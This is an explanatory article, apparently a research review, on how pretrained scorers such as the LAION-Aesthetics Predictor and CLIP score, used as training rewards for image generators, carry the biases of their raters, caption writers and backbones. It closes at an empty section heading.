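# Whose judgments are inside the off-the-shelf scorers used as training rewards

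## How a scorer turns people's judgments into a training reward

Developers usually build an image generator or a chatbot in two stages. They first train the model to imitate a large collection of pictures or text, then adjust it until people like what it produces. Asking people about every output would be slow and expensive, so developers use a second model that predicts what a person would think of an output and returns the prediction as a number. Few teams train this second model themselves. They download one that another group trained earlier, on answers from people the new team did not choose.

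A *scorer* is any trained model that gives an image or a text a single number. A *reward* is the number that developers train or steer a generator to increase.

In 2022 LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets of captioned web images, wanted to find the good-looking pictures in a collection of billions. It had ratings, each between 1 and 10, from people who had answered the question "How much do you like this image". *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that the group trained a small model to predict those ratings, sorted 2.37 billion images with it, and gave the results to the team behind Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image generator. That team trained version 1 on the roughly 600 million pictures with a predicted score of 5 or more.

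A year later, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 further, this time to raise its score on the same predictor. Their prompts were the names of 45 common animals. During training, the generator's output changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, which no prompt had requested. This is probably because the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, as the paper mentions. The same ratings therefore influenced this generator twice, first through the selection of its training images and then through the reward.

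A scorer's *rater pool* is the people whose ratings, choices or labels it learns to predict. A scorer can also depend on a larger model, its *backbone*. The LAION predictor, for example, receives an *embedding* instead of the picture itself. An embedding is the list of numbers by which the backbone represents the picture. The LAION predictor's backbone is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, not to predict ratings. A scorer can therefore carry associations that no rater put there. Its full origin, or *provenance*, includes the items judged, the raters, the question they were asked, the method of combining their answers and the backbone.

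### From answers to a number

When people gave ratings, the scorer is usually trained by regression. The simplest scorer is a linear model, such as the LAION predictor, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Training searches for the weights that bring the predictions closest to the ratings. The aesthetic scorers reviewed in *VILA* (2023), a paper on learning aesthetics from user comments, learn to predict each picture's average rating, called the mean opinion score. A picture that everybody rates 5 therefore has the same target as one that half the raters rate 2 and the other half rate 8.

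Ratings have a familiar weakness, which is that one person's 7 is another person's 5. Many datasets avoid it by showing two outputs and asking which is better. To get a number out of such choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each output has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

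Training adjusts the scorer until this formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. Equal scores mean an even split. If A scores 0.3 higher than B, the formula gives a 57% chance that a rater chooses A. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The same gap of 0.3 can come from a hundred people who would each choose A 57% of the time or from a hundred who split firmly, 57 against 43.

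The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. A scorer's scale is therefore mostly an accident of how it was built. PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between generated images, scores typical pictures in the low twenties in some published results, while HPS, another such scorer, gives them about 0.3. Whether a gap between two scores is small depends on the scorer's scale.

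### Five uses, from the weakest pull to the strongest

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of image scorers, lists where developers use them. The same downloaded file can serve all of these uses.

Evaluation is the use of a scorer that least affects what models produce. A team scores the outputs of two models and reports which did better. This changes no picture or model, though teams tend to keep whatever scored higher. The weakness of evaluation is that scorers resemble one another. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a newer Stable Diffusion model to raise its PickScore and checked the result with other scorers. In one run without the penalty that normally holds a model near its starting point, the average score rose from 5.39 to 6.15 on the LAION predictor and from 0.87 to 1.24 on ImageReward, another scorer trained on human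 preferences. But the outputs had converged on a single style, with different random starts giving nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality checks missed this because they overlap with PickScore.

Filtering happens earlier, on the data. A developer sets a threshold score and discards everything below it, so the amount kept depends heavily on the threshold. In LAION's collection, about 600 million images scored at least 5, 12 million scored at least 6, and 625,000 scored at least 6.5. A high threshold also magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.3 apart. The higher-scoring group makes up 56% of what is kept if the threshold is midway between the averages, and 72% if it is three points above the lower average.

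In best-of-n selection, the developer generates n candidates and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. This does not change the generator, and it cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used selection from 16 candidates as a baseline. At that setting, a kind of picture that made up 1% of outputs can make up at most 16% after selection.

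Optimising the starting noise goes further without changing the model's weights. Most current image generators turn a field of random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) computes how the score would change if each number in the noise changed slightly, then moves the noise in the direction that raises the score. It repeats this up to 50 times for each image, which takes 20 to 50 seconds. It also combines several scorers and adds a term that keeps the noise looking like ordinary noise, because past a certain point the search finds pictures that score highly because of the scorer's errors.

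The strongest use of a scorer is fine-tuning, which changes the generator for every later user and prompt. One family of methods uses reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes pictures, the scorer rates them, and training makes the steps that led to high ratings more likely.

- DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats each step of removing noise as a decision. It needs nothing from the scorer except the number.
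- Flow-GRPO extends the approach to flow-matching models, which normally follow a fixed path from noise to picture. Liu and colleagues add randomness to the path, generate 24 images for each prompt, and reward each image by how far it beats the group's average, divided by the spread of scores in the group.
- DanceGRPO, from Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, uses the same comparison within a group for both images and video, with HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score among its rewards.

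Dividing by the group's spread removes differences in scale, so a scorer whose outputs differ by hundredths can influence training as much as one whose outputs range from 1 to 10.

The other family of methods passes the scorer's gradient directly back into the generator. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, calculates how each of the generator's weights affected the final score and adjusts them accordingly. It raised scores on the LAION predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, which does much the same but stops the backward pass at random points because running the full pass made the model collapse.

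Clark and colleagues trained the same generator on the same 45 animal prompts, changing only the scorer, and got quite different pictures. Training on HPSv2 made them more colourful and less photorealistic. Xue and colleagues found that training on HPS-v2.1 alone gave images an unnatural, "oily" look. For the generator FLUX, it raised the HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered the score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects requested, from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP score as a second reward raised the GenEval score to 0.687 but made the gain in HPS score smaller.

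The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" in work related to Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, with these methods spreading from images to video, speech and 3D objects.

### Why a small gap can take over

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that when training uses reward alone, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Even if the scorer captured human preferences perfectly, the model would produce nothing else.

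Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for leaving the original model. Write p0(x) for the probability that the original model produces output x, p(x) for the probability under the new model, and r(x) for the score. Training then maximises the average score minus b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/p0(x)) over the new model's outputs. The number b sets the price of moving away. At the optimum, no small transfer of probability between outputs can improve the total, which gives, for every x,

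r(x) − b(log(p(x)/p0(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for p(x) gives

p*(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(r(x)/b)

The new model is the old one with each output's probability reweighted by the exponential of its score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result and describes it as exponentially tilting the original model.

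If two groups of outputs, such as portraits of two kinds of people, have score distributions of the same shape that differ only by a shift of 0.3, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring group by exp(0.3/b), whatever that shape is. If the groups start out equally common, the higher-scoring group's share becomes 1/(1 + exp(−0.3/b)).

| b | Favoured group starts at 50% | Favoured group starts at 20% |
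|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 99% |

The share formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap divided by b. At b = 1, the generator would show the favoured group 57% of the time, which is how often raters would choose the higher-scoring of two pictures whose scores differ by 0.3. When b is below 1, the generator would show that group more than 57% of the time, exaggerating the raters' preference.

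The same gap would be hard to notice in evaluation. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, a random picture from the favoured group outscores a random picture from the other only 58% of the time, and a benchmark that reports one average per model doesn't show the gap at all. Optimisation magnifies the gap because it applies it inside an exponential. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out a more extreme case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With b at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 between two outputs that were equally likely before training makes one about 10^43 times likelier than the other.

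The assumption of a pure shift matters here. It has to hold far up the range of scores, among pictures that the original generator hardly ever makes, and scoring a few thousand ordinary samples will not settle whether it does. It can also fail in a way that a comparison of averages would miss. If two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average but standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, the more variable group ends up with 92% of outputs at b = 0.1.

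*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a penalty, every output the original model could produce keeps some probability, and presents this as avoiding collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak. Even the losing group in the table keeps 5% at b = 0.1, and GX-Chen and colleagues' losing output is technically possible too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems more accurate. Maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only works against it, so whether the model collapses depends on how developers tune the penalty.

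In practice they set the penalty low or drop it. Liu and colleagues set b to 0.01 when training on PickScore. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. Xue and colleagues omit the penalty by default because they saw little difference in performance without it. These values can't be used directly in the table, because Flow-GRPO rescales the scores and applies the penalty at each denoising step, and because real training stops well short of the optimum. The formula shows which way the reward pulls the model and where the model would end up at the optimum. A small penalty can still help. At 0.01, Liu and colleagues kept the visual variety that they lost without it, and PickScore was only 0.1 lower (23.31 against 23.41). They did not check how the penalty affected who appears in the pictures.

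### What to ask of each scorer

If two outputs score the same, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the original model. A generator that drew mostly men before training will still do so after training with a perfectly neutral scorer, so skewed outputs don't prove that the scorer is skewed. A narrow rater pool doesn't prove it either, and even when the pool is narrow and the scorer is skewed, the raters may not be the cause of the skew. It takes five questions to sort this out for a particular scorer.

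Whoever chooses the items to be rated also shapes the scorer, because raters can only express preferences about the items they are shown. A scorer whose highest-rated training examples are mostly artwork has learned little about good photographs.

For HPSv3, a later scorer in the HPS series, 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in its critique of training every generator towards one shared taste.

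Asking judges "How much do you like this image" invites a different response from asking them "which picture fits the prompt better", and a single score may mix the two.

Annotators often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known language-model projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. To handle disagreement, the developers of HPSv3 first required annotators to match professional artists on 80% of judgments, then trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%, according to Guo and colleagues.

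PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on different people's judgments, but both started from the same version of CLIP. ImageReward started from BLIP, another image-and-text model. When PickScore and HPSv2 both give high scores to the same kinds of images, their raters may have shared a taste for them, or the bias may already have been in CLIP.

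## CLIP score and the web captions behind it

OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the web with the text that appeared alongside them. OpenAI hired no raters for this, so the closest thing CLIP has to a rater pool is the people and businesses who wrote that text. Nobody asked them whether a picture was good, or even whether their words described it.

### From matching captions to a score

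CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length, which is 512 numbers in the version called ViT-B/32. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a large batch of image-text pairs and compute an embedding for every image and every text.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every image and every text in the batch. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
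3. For each image, convert its similarities with all the texts into probabilities that add up to 1. Do the same for each text across all the images.
4. Adjust both networks so that true partners get higher probabilities and mismatched ones get lower probabilities.

If s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and text j, the probability in step 3 is

p(text j | image i) = exp(t · s_ij) / Σ_k exp(t · s_ik)

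where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and t is a number that training also adjusts. In the models OpenAI released, t is 100, so small differences in similarity count for a lot. A text whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than a rival's is about 150 times as likely.

This procedure trains CLIP only to tell captions apart, so it can use any clue in the picture that helps. If web pages mostly put the word "nurse" beside pictures of women, a woman's face is a useful clue that the caption includes "nurse". Training strengthens that link even though the word doesn't specify a gender.

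Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the similarity into a grade for machine-written captions, so that researchers would not need human-written captions to compare them with. For a caption embedding c and an image embedding v,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and a picture's embedding was (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. A caption with the embedding (−3, 4, 0) has length 5, so its cosine with the picture is (−3 + 8 + 0) / (3 × 5) = 0.33. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which gives 0.83. A caption at (0, 4, −3) has a cosine of 0.13 and scores 0.33. A caption at (4, −3, 0) has a cosine of −0.13 and scores zero, because the formula replaces negative cosines with zero.

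With real pictures, Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and never saw a negative one. They chose the factor of 2.5 to stretch those values to between 0 and 1. Other papers report the plain cosine, or the cosine times 100, and call that CLIP score too.

### Who wrote the captions

OpenAI collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each of about 500,000 search terms, a cap that kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. The terms came from English sources. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists four: WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and the single words, two-word phrases and article titles of English Wikipedia. A subject that Wikipedia's English-speaking editors had ignored was therefore less likely to be included.

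OpenAI has disclosed much less about where the pairs came from. Its model card, quoted in *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), mentions crawling "a handful of websites" and adding existing datasets such as YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos. One of the dataset's builders explained on GitHub that the text was usually a title followed by a description. OpenAI has not named the websites or fully described its filtering, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists the dataset as unreleased. Outsiders know that the captions were in English, but they have to infer the rest from what web captions are generally like.

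Many web captions are poor. Large image datasets usually rely on alt text, the description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind users. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular home pages, where 22.1% of images had no alt text and 10.9% of the rest had useless alt text, such as "blank". Site owners also write alt text to rank higher in search results.

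Careful writers also leave things out, because readers can see the picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines how this habit, known as reporting bias, limits what models learn about things like negation and time. A CLIP-style model trained on data that included translated captions from other languages did worse on the paper's tests than one trained on English captions alone. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages omit the same information. One model trained on machine translations is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it suggests that adding languages will not fully correct the bias.

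### What OpenAI's own audit found

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI tested the model on 10,000 photos from FairFace, a set of faces labeled by race, gender and age. CLIP picked one of 21 descriptions for each photo. Fourteen descriptions combined race and gender, four were non-human (such as "animal" and "gorilla") and three were about crime (such as "thief").

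CLIP assigned a non-human description to 14.4% of the photos of Black people and to less than 8% of the photos of any other group. It assigned a crime description to 24.9% of White faces, 24.4% of Indian faces, 16.4% of Black faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces. Men's faces received a crime description 16.5% of the time and women's 9.8%.

The results also depended heavily on the available descriptions. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the list, the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human description fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. That remedy isn't available when CLIP score is a reward, because each image is scored against a fixed prompt. The percentages don't carry over to generators, since the audit measured which text CLIP matched to a given face, while a generator's reward depends on which face best fits a given text. The associations behind the percentages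 might still carry over. The numbers are five years old, but OpenAI's released weights have not changed since.

### How CLIP decided what went into public datasets

In 2021 no public dataset was large enough to train a model like CLIP from scratch. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set out to provide one in *LAION-400M*. They took image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used CLIP to discard pairs that did not seem to match, which were those with a cosine similarity below 0.3.

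LAION lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pairs selected from about 50 billion candidates. DataComp, a research competition in assembling training data, started with a pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool. DataComp's standard CLIP filter kept the top 30%, a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 or 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

One company's model, trained on data that nobody else could inspect, thus determined most of what these public datasets contained. Researchers then trained open versions of CLIP on the datasets, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's images. Chuang and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate an existing one. In CLIP's model card, OpenAI had ruled out any deployed use of the model, and Hong and colleagues argue that filtering data for a deployed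 generator is such a use.

Birhane and colleagues used a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins to show how the threshold could go wrong. A text that called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag had a similarity of 0.28, while one that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag had 0.31. LAION-400M's filter would have dropped the accurate text and kept the insulting one. In CLIP's training formula, that gap makes the insulting text roughly twenty times as likely as the accurate one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the insulting text also mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, which are in the picture. Birhane and colleagues call such examples corner cases, but their point is that they found them easily.

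They also searched LAION-400M's captions. Of the pairs whose caption contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34.1% also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.5% for "nun". The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", which must have caught some innocent pages, and there is no figure for neutral words for comparison. Even so, LAION had put the share of unsafe content in the whole dataset at under 1%.

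Hong and colleagues' data suggest that the source of this is the web itself rather than CLIP. In a sample from CommonPool, 4,104 pairs came from sites that a commercial service had classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. CLIP's filter let many of these through (1,038, or 25%) but did not favour them, since it kept 30% of pairs overall.

### Who gets filtered out

Hong and colleagues ran the DataComp filter, with ViT-L/14, on a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool. The filter kept 3.84 million pairs. They then compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

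English captions passed more often than captions in other languages. They made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000, and 48% of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30%, which implies that about 20% of the captions in other languages passed and that English made up about 57% of what remained. Pairs from websites in Western countries also passed more often than pairs from elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, this difference was smaller and sometimes disappeared, so language probably explains much of it.

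The results for people are harder to interpret. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess gender and age in 11,000 images that each showed a single face. Men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% after it, so men's share of the faces rose from 59% to 62%. Among young people, however, female faces passed more often than male ones.

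Hong and colleagues grouped faces by how close they were, in CLIP's own embedding, to reference photos of people who had stated their race. The group nearest the Black reference photos passed the filter most often, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups. This doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that the filter further reduces groups that were already scarce, because White faces made up two-thirds of the images.

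Most of the 20 websites with the highest pass rates were online shops or sellers of stock photos. Stock photo sites had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher than the next category. Their captions describe plainly what is in the picture because customers find pictures by searching for words. A high CLIP similarity therefore partly reflects that the caption was written by someone with something to sell.

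None of this proves that CLIP scores two otherwise identical image-text pairs differently because of who is in them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on sites that write good alt text, in which case even an unbiased filter would pass some groups more often than others.

### What English-only training costs

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) got closer to a cause by training its own models and changing only the data. It used SigLIP, Google's close relative of CLIP, which scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. One version trained only on images with English captions, and another trained on images from all over the world with the captions machine-translated into English. Each trained on 10 billion pairs, and every run was repeated three times.

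| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Guessing the country from a photo, after 25 examples of each | 23.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard object test with mostly Western photos | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a photo in COCO, also mostly Western | 59.3% | 54.0% |

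Developers who choose a model by its ImageNet or COCO results will therefore choose the English-only one without seeing where it performs worse. Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after a quality filter had removed about 60% of the data and found the same pattern.

The household photos come from Dollar Street, a collection that records each family's monthly income. The English-only model correctly named 29.9% of objects in homes with up to $200 a month and 62.4% in homes with more than about $2,000. Training on worldwide data narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so English-only filtering explains about five points of it and the rest has other causes. Poor households may appear in few web pictures in any language, and the test's object names, which came from ImageNet, may suit richer homes better.

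This is the best evidence that a narrow set of caption writers can by itself produce a skewed model, since the compared runs had the same design and amount of training. It covers recognition by one small SigLIP model, not OpenAI's CLIP, but similar errors would matter in a reward. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. If a scorer makes that mistake, a generator that correctly draws the Milad Tower may get no reward.

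### Newer encoders

The audits above all date from before 2025, and newer models have closed some of the gaps. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained on a mixture of 90% English and 10% non-English web pages. They also filtered the data to weaken associations with gender. In one of their tests, a model has to match pictures of random objects, such as cars, with "men" or "women", and they measure how far its choices are from an even split. The original SigLIP was 35.5 points away, and SigLIP 2 was 7.3. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but Tschannen and colleagues found very minor benefits or none when they broke that result down by income.

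For MetaCLIP 2, Chuang and colleagues at Meta dropped the English filter. They built separate lists of search terms for more than 300 languages and balanced common and rare subjects within each language. Earlier multilingual models had performed worse in English than English-only models. The larger of two MetaCLIP 2 models avoided this, with 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet against 80.5% for an English-only version. The smaller model was still less accurate than its English-only version.

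*Clipstral* (2026), which introduces another multilingual encoder, compares recent models on XM3600, a set of photos with captions in 36 languages. The figures are the percentage of searches in which the correct match came first.

| Encoder | English | Average of 35 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Clipstral | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2 (bigG) | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 53.4 | 49.7 |
| PE-Core-G | 56.3 | 13.7 |
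| TIPSv2-g | 58.0 | 3.9 |

So developers can now choose an encoder that handles other languages about as well as English, but they have to check, because some recent encoders barely work in other languages. One weakness of XM3600, which Pouget and colleagues had already noticed, is that many of its photos from non-Western countries seem to have been taken by tourists. When the captions were in English, the team's English-only and worldwide models did equally well on the test. The team also found that the non-English captions were more detailed and so easier to match, which may be why two of the encoders do better in other languages than in English. A model can also do well on XM3600, which measures language, and still fail to recognise a stove in a poor household.

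A team that computes CLIP score with OpenAI's 2021 weights gets none of these improvements.

### The case for CLIP score

The main argument for CLIP score is that it measures whether a picture fits its text, regardless of taste. A preference model is trained on what people like to look at, and may give a drab picture a low score even when the prompt asked for one. CLIP wasn't trained on these preferences, so it can do better than preference models on unusual prompts, including requests for deliberately ugly pictures.

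There is good evidence that CLIP score tracks literal accuracy. Hessel and colleagues compared it with experts' ratings of captions for Flickr photos. On a scale where 100 would be perfect agreement in ranking, it reached 51.2, while the best earlier metric reached 50.1 using several human-written captions for each photo. They also gave it pairs of captions that differed in one noun, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", and it scored the correct one higher 87% of the time. When Xue and colleagues added CLIP score as a second reward, the outputs contained more of the requested objects, which also supports this.

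The argument is much weaker when both captions are accurate. Between two correct human-written captions, CLIP score agreed with the majority of annotators only 56.5% of the time, little better than chance. The annotators had seen another caption instead of the photo, which may have put CLIP score at a disadvantage. It also did worse than older metrics on news captions, where a reader needs to know who the people are and what happened.

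All these tests held the picture fixed and varied the text. Reward-guided optimisation holds the prompt fixed and varies the picture, and most prompts leave many details unspecified. A picture of a male doctor and one of a female doctor fit "a photo of a doctor" equally well, so a score that measured only fit would be the same for both, but their CLIP scores may differ. When Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, it attached the labels "doctor" and "executive" disproportionately often to the men. Even if the difference in cosine is only a few hundredths, Flow-GRPO's rescaling can make it count heavily when the candidates are otherwise similar.

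## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and its raters

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, unlike CLIP score, learned from people's ratings of pictures. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who had founded LAION a year earlier, built it in 2022.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how he did it from his announcement, code, dataset pages and a ten-minute video. They call this trace ethnography, which means working out what people did from the documents they left behind. The video was unlisted, and the team came across the link in an old message on LAION's Discord server.

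### How Schuhmann built it

For version 1, Schuhmann fitted a linear model to 5,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures. He found the results encouraging and used the model to select collections of 8 million and 120 million high-scoring web images.

For version 2, which developers mostly use today, Schuhmann added many more of those ratings, a set of rated logos and a large set of rated photographs. He also tried more complicated networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he kept a linear model because it gave "in our subjective view the visually most appealing results" when it ranked LAION's images. In the video, he said he included each dataset once, without extra weight for any of them, because he liked that result best. He also said he could no longer find some of his code, and he asked for volunteers to improve on his work. By January 2026, LAION had not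 released a successor.

IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, part of a public library of image scorers, includes the finished network. It has five layers, which turn CLIP's 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally one. Most networks apply a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero, but this code has those steps switched off. Without them, five layers can do no more than one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. The whole predictor comes down to

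score = w · v + c

where v is the picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, w is a list of 768 weights and c is a constant.

A feature that CLIP represents as a direction in the embedding therefore raises or lowers the score by the same amount in every picture. If blur lowers the score, it does so equally in a photo of a racing car and a passport photo, unless CLIP represents the two kinds of blur differently. If two groups of pictures have average embeddings m_A and m_B, the gap between their average scores is exactly w · (m_A − m_B). Any gap therefore depends on both the ratings, which shape w, and CLIP, which produces the embeddings.

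### Three sets of ratings

Taylor and colleagues counted the pictures and the ratings per picture in each dataset. Multiplying the two gives the number of votes.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 AI-generated images | 26,730 web images, mainly logos |
| Raters | Users of a photo contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 volunteers |
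| Average ratings per picture | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Votes | 53.7 million | 176,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of all votes | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Share of training pictures | 60% | 34% | 6% |

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) gathered the photographs and votes in AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers compete on set themes. The voters were choosing contest winners, and nobody asked them for consent to train a model on their votes.

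Nobody has published a count of the voters either, but there are clues about who they were. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, found that 27,557 members had commented on AVA's photographs, 3,983 of them at least 100 times. About 77% of the comments included a technical word such as "exposure" or "lighting", so many of the commenters were looking at the pictures as photographers do. Buschek and Thorp (2024), in *Models All The Way Down*, examined the site's list of its 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the US, Canada or Europe.

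DPChallenge was running by September 2002, although Taylor and colleagues date its founding to 2006. The site's *Challenge History* lists contests from that month onward, including one on the theme "Garbage" that drew 206 entries and 55,475 votes. *Weekly Digital Photography Challenges Stimulate Creativity*, an early newspaper profile by West, reports that two college friends started the site in January 2002. AVA's oldest photographs could therefore be four years older than Taylor and colleagues suppose. This slightly strengthens their argument that the voters were mostly Western, since even fewer people elsewhere were online in 2002.

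John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected Simulacra Aesthetic Captions with a Discord bot that generated pictures from users' prompts and let users rate them. In *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, the notes that accompany the code, he wrote that its purpose was to train models "to guide AI generated imagery into better satisfying human preferences". The 50 most active raters supplied 87.4% of the ratings, about 3,000 each. Pressman warned that they were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". He had not surveyed them and only assumed that most lived in the US and Europe.

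LAION's volunteers rated the logos so that the predictor could better judge pictures containing text. The dataset's page, *aesthetic logo ratings*, lists separate averages for how professional a logo looked and how much the raters liked it. Schuhmann's announcement mentions only "aesthetic ratings", so it is unclear which average he used. He also gave the number of logos as 15,000. If he trained on that many, logos made up closer to 4% than 6% of the training pictures.

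### Why a few hundred people count for so much

Schuhmann averaged each picture's ratings and gave every picture equal weight in training. The generated images and logos received about 215,000 of the 53.9 million votes (0.4%) but make up 173,102 of the 428,632 training pictures (40%). One rating in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions therefore had about as much influence as 175 votes on dpchallenge.com. If the 50 most active Simulacra raters judged the same mix of pictures as everyone else, they set the targets for about 30% of the training data.

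Not weighting pictures by their number of votes wasn't necessarily a mistake. A photograph with 210 votes is still only one photograph, and weighting by votes would have left pictures outside AVA with almost no influence on the model. But the choice affects whose taste the predictor is likely to reflect. Buschek and Thorp conclude that the idea of visual appeal behind Midjourney, a commercial image generator, came from "a handful of esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin. The vote counts support the claim about the nerds better than the one about the engineer, because he cast one of about 210 votes on each photograph, whereas a rater on Discord was usually the only person to judge a picture.

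A single rating is also a much noisier target than an average of many. According to *NIMA* (2017), a paper on predicting image ratings, about half of AVA's photographs have ratings with a standard deviation above 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the average of 210 votes has a standard error of about 0.1, while a single vote is typically off by 1.4. Random errors mostly cancel out over 146,372 pictures, but a consistent liking for fantasy art does not, because the same people keep expressing it.

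Averaging also makes top scores rare for photographs, because hundreds of people almost never all give the same one a 9 or 10. Murray and colleagues report that 99.77% of AVA's averages lie between 2 and 8, which leaves fewer than 600 photographs below 2 or above 8. A picture with one rating can score 10 on one person's opinion. If the volunteers gave 9 or 10 to one picture in twenty, generated images and logos would outnumber photographs at the top of the scale by more than ten to one. That would explain why the highest-rated pictures were mostly artwork, and why the animals in Black and colleagues' generated images turned into drawings when they trained their generator on this score.

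### What a contest score leaves out

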